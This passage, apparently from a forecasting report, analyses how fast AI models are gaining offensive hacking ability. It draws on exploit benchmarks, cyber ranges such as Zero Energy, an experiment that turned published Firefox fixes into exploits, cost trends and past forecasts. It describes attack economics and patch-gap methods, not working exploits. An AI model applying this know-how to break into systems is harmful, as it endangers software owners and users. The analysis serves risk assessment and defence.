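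Multiplying the two growth rates together would be wrong. Most of the fall in price comes from newer, cheaper models matching what an expensive one could do before, while AISI's trend follows the best models, which often cost more. After a year, an attacker with the same budget can buy many attempts at the old level of ability or fewer at the new one, but can't get the full gain from both.

The 13-fold figure also comes from mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell at different speeds in different fields, and much faster just after a model first reached a score (75-fold a year) than two years later (4.7-fold). The early rate may be the relevant one for exploits that have just become possible, but nobody has measured that rate for exploits.

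AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a 2.5-fold fall that is close to the pace of a 13-fold annual fall. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 after five months and cost $0.28 per task instead of $12.50, a 45-fold fall. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that were easy for both models.

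The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was not good value on longer attacks. A 100-million-token run on AISI's ranges costs an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, so one Opus 4.5 run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and extra runs add little if they all stall at the same step.

Buyers may also see a smaller fall in price than Epoch AI's figure suggests. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, and after adjusting for quality the fall was about 52%, or roughly twofold. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper. Both results can be right, because Zhu's index follows the whole market, while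 Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. An attacker who switches to the cheapest adequate model would see a fall closer to the 13-fold one.

### Heelan's experiment

Security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) that computing would soon matter more than people in producing exploits. He had used an AI agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and then asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different mitigations and goals. Each agent got ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5.

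The agents wrote more than 40 different working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents working on it in parallel. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and his budget ran out while the models were still producing new approaches.

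From this, Heelan concluded that a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks would soon depend on its "token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". This requires a model that can search for a solution without human help, and a fast and accurate way to check whether it has found one. For exploits, a program can do this checking on a private copy of the target.

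Heelan was cautious about the first condition because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox and is much less complex, and because the exploits relied on known gaps in the mitigations. Later tests justified this caution. In ExploitGym's six-hour runs, the extra time and tokens helped Mythos Preview but hardly helped the older Opus 4.6.

A newer comparison shows the same thing for whole networks. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50, although a set-up error had given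 the model a head start. Token throughput could well limit attackers who have Astra, but those who had only Sol needed a better model first.

Even Astra can't solve some challenges this way. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at equal token prices, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

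### When an attacker cannot keep trying

The main objection to Heelan's claim is that checking an exploit against a real target is often slow, noisy or possible only once. A slow check limits the number of attempts, however cheap the tokens are. If each test takes an hour on a physical device, 100 tests take more than four days unless the attacker buys more devices. A noisy check accepts some exploits that don't work. If p = 1% and the check wrongly accepts 1% of failures, about half of the accepted exploits would be failures, and more attempts would not improve that share.

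Heelan thought that the QuickJS experiment provided less evidence about tasks where an attacker may have only one chance. An attacker can develop a browser exploit in private and wait to use it until it works. But breaking into a particular network, moving through it and staying there all require some trial and error on the real systems, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

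The effect on repeated attempts is large. If each failed attempt has a probability q of ending the operation, then with an unlimited budget

chance of success before detection = p / (p + q(1 − p))

With p = 1% and q = 10%, the chance of eventual success is only 9%, no matter how many tokens the attacker can afford. If a better model raises p to 10%, the chance rises to 53%. When a failed attempt can end the attack, a forecaster should therefore give more weight to the success rate of a single attempt than to token prices.

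AISI says its cyber ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy either. A model can therefore use 100 million tokens on trial and error without being shut out, so the curves showing performance rising with token use may overstate what the same number of tokens would achieve against a defended network.

Heelan suggests watching for progress in site reliability engineering, a legitimate job with the same difficulty. These engineers keep companies' production systems running, and they can't experiment freely because a mistake, such as deleting the main database, may be impossible to undo. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies begin selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, the same models could probably carry out many of the intrusion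 steps that an attacker can't rehearse.

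## Where success may level off on hardened targets

More tokens and more attempts help an attacker only if the target has an exploitable flaw. If many hardened targets have none, success rates will level off below 100% even if time horizons keep doubling, and a forecast based on the doubling time will be too high. Researchers have predicted a plateau before, for example in the money models steal in SCONE-bench, and it had not arrived by May 2026. But SCONE-bench consists of contracts that attackers had already exploited, so every one had an exploitable flaw.

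### Bugs without exploits and defences that add steps

Many bugs cannot be exploited, including an estimated 30–40% of those in ExploitGym. This limits the share of bugs a model can exploit, but it has less effect on the share of products an attacker can break into, because an attacker needs only one exploitable bug per product. For example, if a program has ten unknown flaws and a model has an independent 5% chance of finding and exploiting each, it has about a 40% chance of exploiting at least one.

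Mitigations reduce this advantage by adding steps. In Firefox, a flaw in the code that displays web pages gives an attacker control of a sandboxed process, and the attacker needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and take over the whole browser. Mythos Preview found several such sandbox escapes for Mozilla, Firefox's developer. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that an attacker would have to combine them with other exploits for a full compromise. Mozilla let the model start as if it had already taken over the sandboxed process, so these results don't show how often it would complete both steps.

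As with the steps of an exploit, a model's chance of getting past every barrier is the product of its chances at each one, so if the model keeps improving, extra barriers only delay success. The mitigations in ExploitGym removed most of the models' successes, but the number that remained still grew between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Success will level off permanently only if at least one barrier has no flaw that a model can find.

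### Whether well-audited software runs out of flaws

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is a good place to look for such a barrier because it is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and reported four others that turned out to be false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, published the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026). He saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

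Stenberg's report fits the idea that good software runs out of flaws. If earlier tools had already found most of the flaws AI can find in curl, a better model would have few left to find.

However, SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a curl release soon afterward fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier update. One of them had been in the code for 25 years. A community effort found these flaws after Mythos Preview had found only one, so the model's search in May was weak evidence of how many flaws curl still had.

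The severity of the flaws also supports the plateau argument. Of the 18, four were of medium severity and 14 were low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, about another AI scan, describes most of the findings as theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. They were so trivial that he considered leaving the programme. Serious flaws in well-audited software may therefore run out long before minor ones do.

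A severity rating covers one flaw at a time, but attackers can combine several. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview on their own software and reported that it chained low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. Nobody has shown that curl's 18 flaws can be chained this way.

### FrontierCyber

A single program can't show how common unbreakable targets are. Irregular's FrontierCyber covers far more programs, with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw or set route to the objective. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others can require exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up.

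Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, where it solved 86 challenges, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. The odds of success rose 3.5-fold between the two models, compared with 1.7-fold on ExploitGym's older bugs. If success on real products were generally close to a plateau, the odds should have risen less on FrontierCyber than on ExploitGym.

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the results look very different from one level to the next.

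| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

Sol's success rate was three percentage points higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. That difference could be chance, but if the difficulty scale worked, Sol should have done much worse on the Hard challenges. For example, if Medium challenges took experts four times as long as Easy ones, and Hard challenges took four times as long as Medium ones, the usual logistic curve would predict that a model that solves 14% of the Easy challenges would solve 4% of the Medium ones and 1% of the Hard ones.

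Predicted difficulty had some effect on Astra's results. It solved far more Easy challenges than challenges at any other level, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. A forecaster who knew Sol's scores and Astra's score on Easy might have assumed that the odds of success would rise equally at every level from Sol to Astra. The forecast would then have been that Astra would solve about two thirds of the challenges on both Medium and Hard, roughly twice what it achieved.

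A likely reason is that a real product's difficulty depends on which flaws it contains, which nobody knows when setting the difficulty level. A product rated "Easy" may have no flaw the model can find and exploit, and one rated "Hard" may have a serious mistake in an obscure feature. On Cybench, by contrast, the organisers built each puzzle around a known solution, and human solve times predicted the models' early results well. Any forecast that places a real target on a scale of human hours has the same problem, because the hours are hard to estimate before somebody has succeeded.

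### What the Elite failures can show

The zero success rate at the Elite level is the best evidence for a plateau in Irregular's results, but it rests on few challenges. Irregular doesn't say how many are Elite. If the percentages in the table are shares of challenges solved, Sol's success rate was at most 17.5% at every level, so its 34 successes came from at least 195 Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, which leaves at most 31 Elite ones.

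Thirty-one failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%. That limit is higher if there are fewer than 31 Elite challenges. On the logistic curve, raising the success rate from 9% to 50% takes slightly more than three doublings of the horizon, or about 15 months at AISI's pace. So the Elite challenges could be beyond any model, or Astra could have been little more than a year from solving half of them.

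Irregular also writes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". For example, Astra found a new memory flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it. Astra's exploit for a widely used database system went further, running code with the full privileges of the database server on several release lines, including the latest.

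According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra broke out of a browser sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and that in another test it chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain the highest level of access. These results don't necessarily conflict with Irregular's, since the targets were probably different and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Together, the tests show that the model could exploit some hardened systems but not others under Irregular's test conditions. Neither set of tests gives a success rate for hardened targets as a group.

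The vagueness of "hardened" is a problem for safety rules as well as forecasts. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can develop exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Whether a model meets that criterion depends on which systems count as hardened and how many of them count as "many".

### Zero Energy

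AISI built its own hardened target, a cyber range called Zero Energy, and models beat it much sooner than AISI had expected. The range simulates a company network that follows many recommended security practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI planted no way in, so any route in had to rely on a weakness that the builders had overlooked or accepted.

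| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

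GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, which weakens the case for a plateau. Its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. A forecaster who had only the failures of Sol, from the same company's previous generation of models, could have concluded that careful design and the lack of a planted route made the network unbreakable for AI.

Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, so only time and cost can distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in a little over a third of the other's time and for about 40% of the cost. Once a model nearly always succeeds, falling costs are a better measure of progress than the success rate.

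But all the runs took place on one network, so they are more like 12 attempts at one bug than attempts at 12 different bugs. The models may have found the same overlooked weakness every time. A 100% success rate on Zero Energy does not rule out a much lower rate on other hardened networks, just as Sol's zero did not rule out a higher one. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

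The test conditions also favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and it warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Thesis9 also mentions a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and it is unclear how many of the model's 12 runs would have succeeded without it.

Nobody was defending the network either, and Irregular's tests suggest that this could matter a great deal. Astra did better than Sol in almost every category, but on evasion tasks it succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. These figures are rough because the whole suite has only 22 tasks. Still, if models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other hacking skills, their success against defended networks will grow more slowly than their success on AISI's ranges.

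Zero Energy is indirect evidence about exploit writing because the task was to find an attack path through a whole network, where an intruder can often go around the best-protected machine. Someone who has to exploit a particular browser bug can't choose an easier one. Success at writing exploits for the best-protected software could therefore level off while models break into more and more of the networks that use it.

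### Exploits built from published fixes

Browsers are among the best-protected software in wide use, yet Z.ai's GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, broke into six successive versions of Firefox in an Epoch AI experiment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, an interval called the patch gap.

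KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code, labeled as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. GLM 5.3 received the version of Firefox to attack, simple tools, and the information that was public on that version's release day. After an initial instruction to look for fixes that users did not yet have, it worked alone. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the visitor loaded the page, without any further action.

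The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Total spending on Firefox was over $100,000 because it included building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore have setup costs beyond the $1,000, but would pay them only once for many attacks.

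Working from a published fix is much easier than searching for an unknown flaw. The fix shows which lines of code were wrong and how the developers corrected them, so the model doesn't have to search an entire browser. It also proves that a flaw existed, whereas a search for unknown flaws may find nothing. Even a short description of the flaw helped GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, and a fix contains much more information.

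The attacker can also choose among all the fixes that have not yet reached users. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. If a model has an independent 44% chance on each of five available fixes, its chance of at least one exploit is about 95%. GLM 5.3 succeeded on all six versions of Firefox it was tested on, but this doesn't mean that it could exploit every bug Mozilla fixed.

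Even so, on the most recent versions, every successful attack combined a bug from the patch gap with an unpublished flaw, which the model needed to get past Firefox's protections. This part of the work is closer to the hard case, but the researchers describe only one unpublished flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how often GLM 5.3 would find a new one.

GLM 5.3 was also six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Attackers could soon have free access to a better model.

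Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers also spent about $100,000 on them. The same model in the same months would have a success rate of 100% on Firefox and zero on Chrome, so an average for "browsers" would be a poor guide to either one. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

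### Defenders change the target

The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future attacks through the patch gap more difficult. Their 100% success rate therefore applies to Firefox before that release, and the same model might do worse on the new version. A benchmark made of old software doesn't change in this way, so a trend fitted to its scores doesn't account for improvements in defense.

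In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Newer mitigations may explain part of the gap. Astra may also have learned about the older bugs in training, or the new selection may be harder.

A simple model shows how defenders could produce a plateau even if every target had a way in. Suppose that better models double the odds of success every A months, while fixes and new mitigations halve them every D months. The two effects partly cancel, and the time in which the odds actually double is N months, where

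1/N = 1/A − 1/D

From GPT-5.5 onwards, the odds of success on ExploitGym doubled about every three months. If defenders' work alone would halve those odds every six months, the odds on current software would still double, but only every six months. If it would halve them every three months, the success rate would level off, whether at 5% or 60%. Forecasters have a rough figure for how fast attackers are improving but none for defenders, whose rate could change quickly once they use the same models as attackers.

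Anthropic's Project Glasswing has already given companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix their own flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that higher spending on the search for flaws may explain much of the increase, and that older models might have found many of the same ones.

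In the short run, finding more flaws can also help attackers, because they can study every published fix. Keeping the source code private gives only limited protection. Without access to the source code, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 Windows kernel fixes into exploits that gave a low-privilege user full control.

For this reason, Ament and colleagues want developers to shorten the patch gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. Suppose a fix reaches users a week after it becomes public and an attacker needs two days to write an exploit. The attacker then has five days to use it. A model that works twice as fast would give the attacker one more day, while cutting the gap to three days would take away four. If the gap were shorter than 12 hours, even GLM 5.3's fastest attempt would have come too late. The attacker's window depends on how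 long the model takes, which a horizon in human hours doesn't measure.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but many organisations will adapt more slowly. Success rates could therefore level off for the software that developers update fastest and keep rising for everything else.

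Irregular compared Astra and Sol on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, which isolates the improvement in the models. It could measure the improvement in defenses by running Sol again on each new snapshot, with the same budget and similar kinds of products. A falling score would show how quickly the targets were getting harder.

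## How earlier forecasts fared and what other methods offer

Three public forecasts for Cybench came due around the end of 2025, and all three were too low. None was about exploits, but they show how far a forecast can miss within a year even when the benchmark and target date are fixed.

### Three forecasts for Cybench

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. They then fitted a curve that relates a model's rating to its benchmark score:

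Elo = c × date + d

log-odds of score = e × Elo + f

Together, the two equations make the log-odds rise linearly over time, just as a horizon with a fixed doubling time does when it is used in the usual logistic curve. Elo ratings are a useful intermediate step because nearly every public model has one, while few have a Cybench score.

The researchers tested the method on 38 older models and six general benchmarks by fitting it to the earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of these tests involved predictions only two months ahead, so they provided little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for the following year.

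Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench in a simple harness and forecast a score of 55% for January 2026. Adding the best scores from public leaderboards, where developers had put more work into the harness, raised the forecast to 66%.

The website AI Digest instead surveyed the public, and 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The best Cybench score was then 35%, and the median respondent expected 62% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the actual figure was 82%. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), drew only eight forecasters, whose median was 70%.

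| Forecast | Predicted score | Target date | Actual odds (at 82%) divided by predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple harness | 55% | January 2026 | 3.7 |
| AI Digest survey | 62% | End of 2025 | 2.8 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, with leaderboard scores | 66% | January 2026 | 2.3 |
| Metaculus | 70% | End of 2025 | 1.9 |

The Metaculus forecasters came closest. They gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 80%, so the actual score of 82% was only mildly surprising by their estimate.

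These three forecasts all concern the same score, so they count as only one test of forecasting. They were nearly right until late in the year. The higher forecast by Pimpale and colleagues implies that the odds of success double about every five months, and that the best score in October 2025 would be 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55% on the public leaderboard that month, when the forecast had been accurate for eight months. The record then rose to 82% by the end of December, a level the forecast did not reach until about July 2026, six months later.

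Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when a model would reach 90%. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 94.1% on 39 of the 40 tasks, so it would have scored about 92% on the full set even if it had failed the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 may have passed 90% in February, but Anthropic tested it on only 35 tasks. A model therefore reached 90% at the start of the interval or before it. The interval extended much further after the best guess than before it.

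The forecasters had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, because most of their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models probably do explain part of why it was too low. But the same method predicted 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. If AI had improved faster than expected in general, that forecast should have been too low as well. AI seems to have improved faster at hacking puzzles than in general ability, and a forecast based on Elo ratings cannot reflect that difference.

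The survey shows the same pattern. Epoch AI found the median forecasts basically right on two of five benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and clearly wrong only on Cybench. Measured in log-odds, respondents expected about half of the progress that took place. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a sceptical group.

A few dozen respondents explained their answers. Many expected AI developers to keep quiet about high hacking scores, because such scores would invite scrutiny. Others said that the benchmark looked hard but didn't extend its past trend, though doing so would have helped. The best score had doubled from 17.5% in August 2024 to 35% by the time of the survey, and continuing that rise in log-odds gives 80% or more for the end of 2025. That forecast would have relied on only two scores, probably from different harnesses, so its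 accuracy would have been partly luck.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members of a forecasting group predicted progress on Cybench particularly well. Their weakest forecasts were for SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench, a machine learning benchmark, where they expected more progress than occurred. They may have been right about hacking because they expected fast progress everywhere, so their success doesn't point to a better method.

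### Forecasts of exploit writing

There seem to be no published forecasts of CyberGym or ExploitGym scores. The closest is a survey question about a much rarer achievement. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time effort. They define an elite exploit as one that works against widely used software, runs code remotely with high privileges and spreads without any action by the victim.

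The median cybersecurity expert answered 2031, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) answered 2029. The survey ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now appear conservative. When the survey ran, models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, so respondents had almost no successful exploits to extrapolate from.

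Nobody can score these forecasts yet. A benchmark result wouldn't settle the question, because the question is about what people can do with AI's help. GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits wouldn't count either, because the victim has to open a web page. The survey also had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, so replacing a few participants could have moved the medians by years.

Forecasters remained cautious about AI progress even after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May expected METR's 80% horizon on software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. That is about 1.2 doublings in roughly eight months, while the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's data would give almost two.

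### One index from about fifteen benchmarks

A forecaster who relies on one benchmark has to start again when models saturate it, which now happens quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, the index of hacking ability on which Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, avoids this problem by combining about fifteen benchmarks on one scale.

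Epoch AI's indexes use the same kind of formula as *BRIDGE*, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Each score is first divided by the benchmark's realistic maximum. Models can be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests. For example, if one model took both Cybench and ExploitGym, its scores help to place both benchmarks on the scale, which in turn helps to place models that took only one of them.

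The collection includes AISI's hacking puzzles at four difficulty levels, two of AISI's cyber ranges, CVE-Bench, SCONE-bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a Microsoft benchmark for defenders. Most scores are for a single attempt, but SCONE-bench allows eight attempts and OpenAI's own cyber ranges allow 16. Epoch AI had to read some of the scores off published charts.

Since early 2025, the best models' scores on the index have risen in a straight line. Because the score enters the formula in log-odds, this means that the odds of success on each benchmark double at regular intervals, though the interval differs between benchmarks. Extrapolating from Cyber-ECI therefore relies on the same basic assumption as extrapolating from a doubling time.

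GPT-5.5 was also above the line when Epoch AI published the index in June 2026. It was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, while Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. Because these intervals overlap, the index alone doesn't firmly establish which model is better, although the exploit benchmarks clearly favour Mythos Preview. Some early comparisons found the two about equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

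Two models above the line could mean that progress has sped up or that two strong releases came close together by chance. AISI faced the same question after the same two models outpaced both its original and revised doubling times. Progress has sped up on Epoch AI's index of general ability, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the slower line would have given a forecast 8 points too low after one year.

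The index solves the problem of saturation, and no single flawed benchmark can distort it much. But it assumes that one number describes hacking ability. Suppose an index consisted only of CyberGym and ExploitGym, with equal weights and slopes. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the log-odds rose by 0.55 on CyberGym and 2.5 on ExploitGym, so the index would rise by about 1.5. Converting that gain back into scores would give Mythos Preview 93% on CyberGym, where it scored 83%, and 66 exploits on ExploitGym, where it wrote 157.

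Cyber-ECI fits a separate slope for each benchmark, which corrects the error if exploit scores always rise faster than crash scores by the same factor. But that factor has varied between about 2 and 4.6 across pairs of models. An index can also show that a model is ahead of trend without showing which skill is responsible.

The index is least informative about how well models find flaws. It mostly measures exploit development, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. If this is right, the gap between models is much smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, and a single score can't represent both.

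### From benchmark scores to the steps of an attack

Neither an index nor a doubling time says what a better score means for a real attack. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to fill this gap with expert judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and calculate the expected yearly damage from each:

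damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by purpose. For an attack in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom, the researchers multiplied ten groups by 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. This gives roughly $102 million in damage a year without AI.

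To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues ordered the tasks in two benchmarks by difficulty and asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with help from a model that could solve every task up to a certain point. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. Nine human experts answered for the ransom attack, discussed their differences and answered again. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer from different professional backgrounds.

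The link closest to exploit writing concerns the step in which the criminals break in through a vulnerable internet-facing application. The estimates with AI in this table come from the simulated experts.

| AI available to the attacker | Most likely chance of getting in | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no useful help | 60% | 25–90% |
| Best model of late 2025 (12.5% on BountyBench) | 66% | 18–93% |
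| A model that reliably solves all of BountyBench | 77% | 25–92% |

The ranges are so wide that they barely distinguish an attacker with no AI from one with a model that solves the entire benchmark. If the central estimates are right, the odds of getting in slightly more than double from the first row to the last. BountyBench scores rise from 12.5% to nearly 100% between the last two rows alone, which is a far larger increase in the odds of success on the benchmark. A doubling time for the benchmark would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast this step gets easier. One reason for the difference is that such criminals can already buy exploits for known flaws, so AI helps them less than it would help someone who needs a new exploit.

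The later steps reduce the effect further. If the chance of getting in rose from 60% to 77% and nothing else changed, the whole attack would succeed 8.2% of the time instead of 6.4%. Even if the first step always worked, the figure would rise only to about 11%.

Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them as forecasts. When they compared human and simulated experts on the ransom attack, the two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total damage. The models also leave out how defenders would respond.

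The approach also can't measure progress beyond a benchmark's maximum score. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task Anthropic gave it, so the risk models would assign the same risk to it and all its successors at every step that depends on Cybench. In the online summary *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers concede that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and they plan to add cyber ranges and records of real incidents. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Yuan and Murphy (2026) propose a similar network of linked probabilities and use phishing as their case study.

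### The next model, the next year and the rare target

The simplest way to forecast the next model's exploit score is to extend the scores of earlier models in its series. OpenAI's results on ExploitGym allow a small test of this. The odds of success rose 2.4-fold from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which scored 15.1% in OpenAI's tests. Another 2.4-fold rise would have put GPT-5.6 Sol at 30%, but it scored 24.9%, a 1.9-fold rise in the odds. OpenAI later reported 30.3% for Sol without a time limit. Repeating the 1.9-fold rise from there would have put GPT-6 Astra at 45%, and it scored 42.4%.

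These errors of five points or less are much smaller than the error in the prediction from CyberGym gains, which predicted 2.9% for Mythos Preview when it scored 17.5%. But these cases were easier, with no jump of that size between the models. The second calculation also benefits from hindsight, because it starts from a score for Sol that OpenAI published only alongside Astra's. A forecast starting from Sol's July score with a six-hour limit would have been 49% for Astra.

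Two tests are very few, and there is little other data to use. ExploitGym has existed only since May 2026. Irregular has reported FrontierCyber scores for only two models, which is enough to calculate a rise but not to show whether it is typical. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench about four months after its release, and scores on the rebuilt version, which uses newer flaws, form a new series.

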